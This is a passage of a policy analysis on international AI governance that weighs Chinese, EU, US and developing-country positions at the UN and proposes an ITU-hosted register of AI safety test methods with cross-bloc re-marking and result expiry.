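China wants the UN involved. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) report in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that, at a UN meeting on 5 May, a Chinese vice minister championed his country's role in shaping UN-led frameworks for AI. They think China gains commercially as well as in reputation, because the spread of Chinese standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and would raise costs for American companies. Although they write as critics, their argument explains why China might welcome UN standards that resemble its own and resist others.

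Xi also talks about safety more readily than Trump does. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. According to China's account of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Speakers at the Brookings dialogue, though, thought WAICO was more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. They also thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. If so, China can keep gaining support abroad whether or not WAICO gets a UN test.

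The European Union looks like the easiest of the three to persuade. In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU asked for independent evidence, a Scientific Panel free of outside pressure, and cooperation to avoid a race to the bottom. The EU already regulates AI by law, and its AI Office has taken part in the Network's testing. But the EU didn't ask the Dialogue to adopt a test. It said success would mean more clarity and a willingness to keep working together, which is a low bar. It would probably insist that reviewers be independent of governments, which could rule out most Chinese institutes and some European ones.

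### What poorer governments asked for

In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, most groups put safety first and only governments put capacity-building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). More than 500 of the written submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

The ranking shows only that governments care about something else more than safety, not how much they care about safety. The published result also groups rich and poor governments together, but it is consistent with what developing countries said elsewhere. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. The co-chairs' meeting summary mentions calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills.

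The UN has less bargaining power if the governments that WAICO wants to recruit mostly want computers and training. China values UN approval partly because it reassures those governments. If a UN mark for safety testing doesn't influence them much, it is worth less to China. The UN has few computers to offer, while China can supply models and Pax Silica has a fund. Poorer countries also hold a majority in the General Assembly, and they would have good reason to vote down any condition that cut them off from cheap models.

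The UN could get around some of this by offering testing as a form of capacity. Suppose Tanzania's education ministry is choosing a chatbot for schools and has no testing institute. A published test result in Kiswahili and a short course on how to read it would be useful to the ministry immediately. This would spread testing, which nearly everyone else ranked first, by giving governments the capacity they ranked first. Someone would have to pay for the translation and training. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes an event where participants raised both the financing gap and the unequal treatment of languages.

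### The UN's own limits

According to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue without new money from the UN's regular budget. The Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and the staff of existing agencies. US funding cuts have also hit the wider organisation hard. The UN therefore can't afford a corps of AI inspectors, and a sponsor that paid for one would gain influence over it.

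The UN may not have a permanent leader in January either. By 4 December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor to Guterres, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report. The leading candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had the support of 11 of the 15 members, but two of the four against her were permanent members, either of which can block her. The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council can't agree, according to Massoud's *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026). Some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker.

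A caretaker Secretary-General is unlikely to set terms for the United States and China. Even a permanent one will start the job knowing that either country could have blocked the appointment and could block a second term.

The Assembly has also mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that a new Secretary-General could give the Dialogue a low priority but couldn't abolish it, because the Assembly created it. A sponsor that accepts conditions in 2027 might reasonably wonder whether anyone will check compliance in 2028.

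### Proposals for linking what already exists

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose a single roadmap with six annexes, which governments would prepare over the first two Dialogues. One annex would be a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Another would provide templates for mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's results without repeating the work. A third would set out three ways to coordinate existing bodies: a council, a mechanism between agencies, or an observatory that tracks them.

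Under the plan, governments would have to negotiate the annexes, but Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe the Dialogue as a place where governments don't negotiate. The General Assembly would need to provide another venue, perhaps the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

Chatham House, a British think tank, favours a looser "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which a UN hub would connect existing initiatives. The think tank accepts that the hub couldn't bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica or WAICO. It expects the most progress among other countries, through what it calls "translation keys" between different sets of rules. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a minimum to aim for by 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and evaluation in several languages. Costa Rica had joined Pax Silica less than two weeks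 earlier, so a country can belong to the American camp and still want the UN to do this work.

A speaker at the Brookings dialogue said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra, without creating new frameworks. The comparison slightly overstates the UN's position, because an orchestra's players have already agreed on what to play. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents involving downloadable models.

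### A scheme that recognises a test

These proposals would make it easier for rival bodies to work together, but a conditional endorsement also needs terms and a way to end. Here is one way it could work, as an illustration. Suppose that in 2027 governments ask the ITU to keep a public register of test methods. The ITU is a sensible host because its members include 194 governments and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, and because it has its own budget and doesn't depend on who replaces Guterres. Chatham House would give the lead on its own plan to ODET. The first entry is the Network's test for fraud and data leaks, since its 156 tasks already exist in English and Mandarin. The register has four rules:

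1. It lists a method and its version number. No organisation receives UN approval for using the method.
2. An institute that wants its results on the register has to publish its scores, settings and margin of error, and the cases where its markers disagreed. It may withhold details that would help a criminal.
3. An institute from outside its own camp marks a random sample of the attempts again.
4. Each result expires after a year, and each method after two, unless someone supplies newer results and a fresh review.

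A Chinese institute could run the tasks on a Chinese model and publish the scores. Singapore's institute, a member of the Network, would then re-mark 30 of the 156 attempts. A Chinese institute would in turn check Singapore's work on an American model. WAICO's Council could vote to accept any result on the register, and each Network member could decide to do the same, without either group having to recognise the other.

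If the first institute had wrongly recorded 16 of the 156 attempts as passes, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. But a single disputed case could be an honest disagreement, and the Network's own markers had many of those. So the reviewer would publish the disputed attempts for others to judge, without ruling that anyone had cheated.

The expiry rule is meant to avoid the problem the Kimberley Process faced when members needed consensus to suspend Zimbabwe. A result expires by default, so its sponsor's allies can't save it by blocking a decision. Renewal shouldn't need a vote either, because blocs would trade votes over it. A member of the ITU's staff would only have to check whether the new results and the review had arrived.

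### What each side would gain and pay

| | China and WAICO | Most of the International Network | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Test results that wary governments might believe, and a say in the method | Wider use of a test they helped to write, and Chinese help with Mandarin | Comparable results on Chinese models |
| Pay | Publishing Chinese models' failures and letting foreigners check the marking | Staff time, and sharing control of the test | Some staff time, and criticism at home for working through the UN |
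| Object to | Chinese models getting the most scrutiny | Reviewers who answer to the Chinese government | Any UN role, and China helping to revise the method |

China's objection is fair. Chatham House describes countries choosing between closed American systems and open Chinese models. Anyone can download and test an open model, so a register without safeguards would contain many failures of Chinese models and few of American ones. The Network's agent exercise included a closed model, which shows that institutes can test one if they get access. The ITU could require every round to cover at least one closed model and one open one, but the developer of the closed model could still refuse, or change the model afterwards.

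The model of the sponsor's choice shows how changing the conditions can change a country's decision. In that model, a sponsor with its own club gained 3.2 from complying. Suppose the burden on China is 0.5 for running the test, 1 for publishing the results and 2 for outside review. The total is 3.5, more than the gain, so China declines. If reviewers see only the recorded attempts and never visit the institute, the burden of review might fall to 1. The total drops to 2.5, and China accepts. If the United States has the same gain and the same burdens, plus 1 for political trouble at home, its total is 3.5 and it declines. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the US government might refuse even terms that China would accept.

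The scheme could start without Washington, as the Network's agent exercise did. American companies might use the test anyway. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit with heads of state on a commission that the ITU helped to launch in July. The auditors that American companies hire under the White House Accord could also use any published method, regardless of who had recognised it. But the Accord's first minimum standards are due in January, long before the UN could set up a register, so the UN could only hope to be included in a later version.

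### Would strict terms drive sponsors away?

If the UN sets conditions, it risks losing sponsors, as the net-zero alliances lost banks. US politics explains the banks' departures better than strict criteria do, but sponsors do sometimes leave, and China could refuse the conditions because it does not need the UN's register.

Withdrawals would damage the register less than they damaged the alliances, which no longer covered a bank's loans once it left. If China withdrew, Singapore could still run the test on any downloadable Chinese model and publish the result. But the register would lose its Chinese reviewers, and WAICO's members might then dismiss it as a Western project. Kenya belongs to both groups and could supply reviewers that both sides would find hard to reject.

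Softer terms also carry a risk, as the Global Compact showed when it attracted thousands of companies by asking very little of them. The register would have no pass mark, so it would list even a model that failed three-quarters of its tasks. That softness seems tolerable as long as the score appears next to the model's name, so that a ministry can compare two models before it buys one. But the UN should insist on outside review, even if China or anyone else offered to join on condition that it be dropped, because a register of unchecked results would repeat the Compact's mistake. The UN could compromise on almost everything else, including how much institutes publish and how often results expire.

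### Can the UN judge its strongest members?

The UN mostly can't set conditions that the United States and China would accept. Tanner and colleagues cite the Scientific Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Either country can also veto the choice of Secretary-General. Even the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards banks help enforce, has avoided blacklisting a great power.

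The register is meant to avoid the problem by leaving the UN very little to judge. The ITU would check whether documents exist, and a rival institute would check the marking. But somebody would still have to choose the reviewer and update the method, and a great power could pressure that person. China might ask the ITU to drop a task that embarrassed a Chinese company, for example. The ITU could draw reviewers by lot and keep every old version of the test public, which would at least make the pressure visible.

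Rival reviewers could also go easy on each other, so that neither side has to explain a bad result. If the institutes published the recorded attempts, university researchers could regrade them and expose the leniency. That would probably be enough for fraud, but it wouldn't work for biological weapons, where a common standard matters most, because nobody could safely publish the attempts.

For those tests, direct talks between Washington and Beijing look more promising than anything the UN could run. If the talks produced an agreed way to assess a model before release, the ITU could list whatever parts the two governments were willing to publish, and the other 191 UN members could use them.
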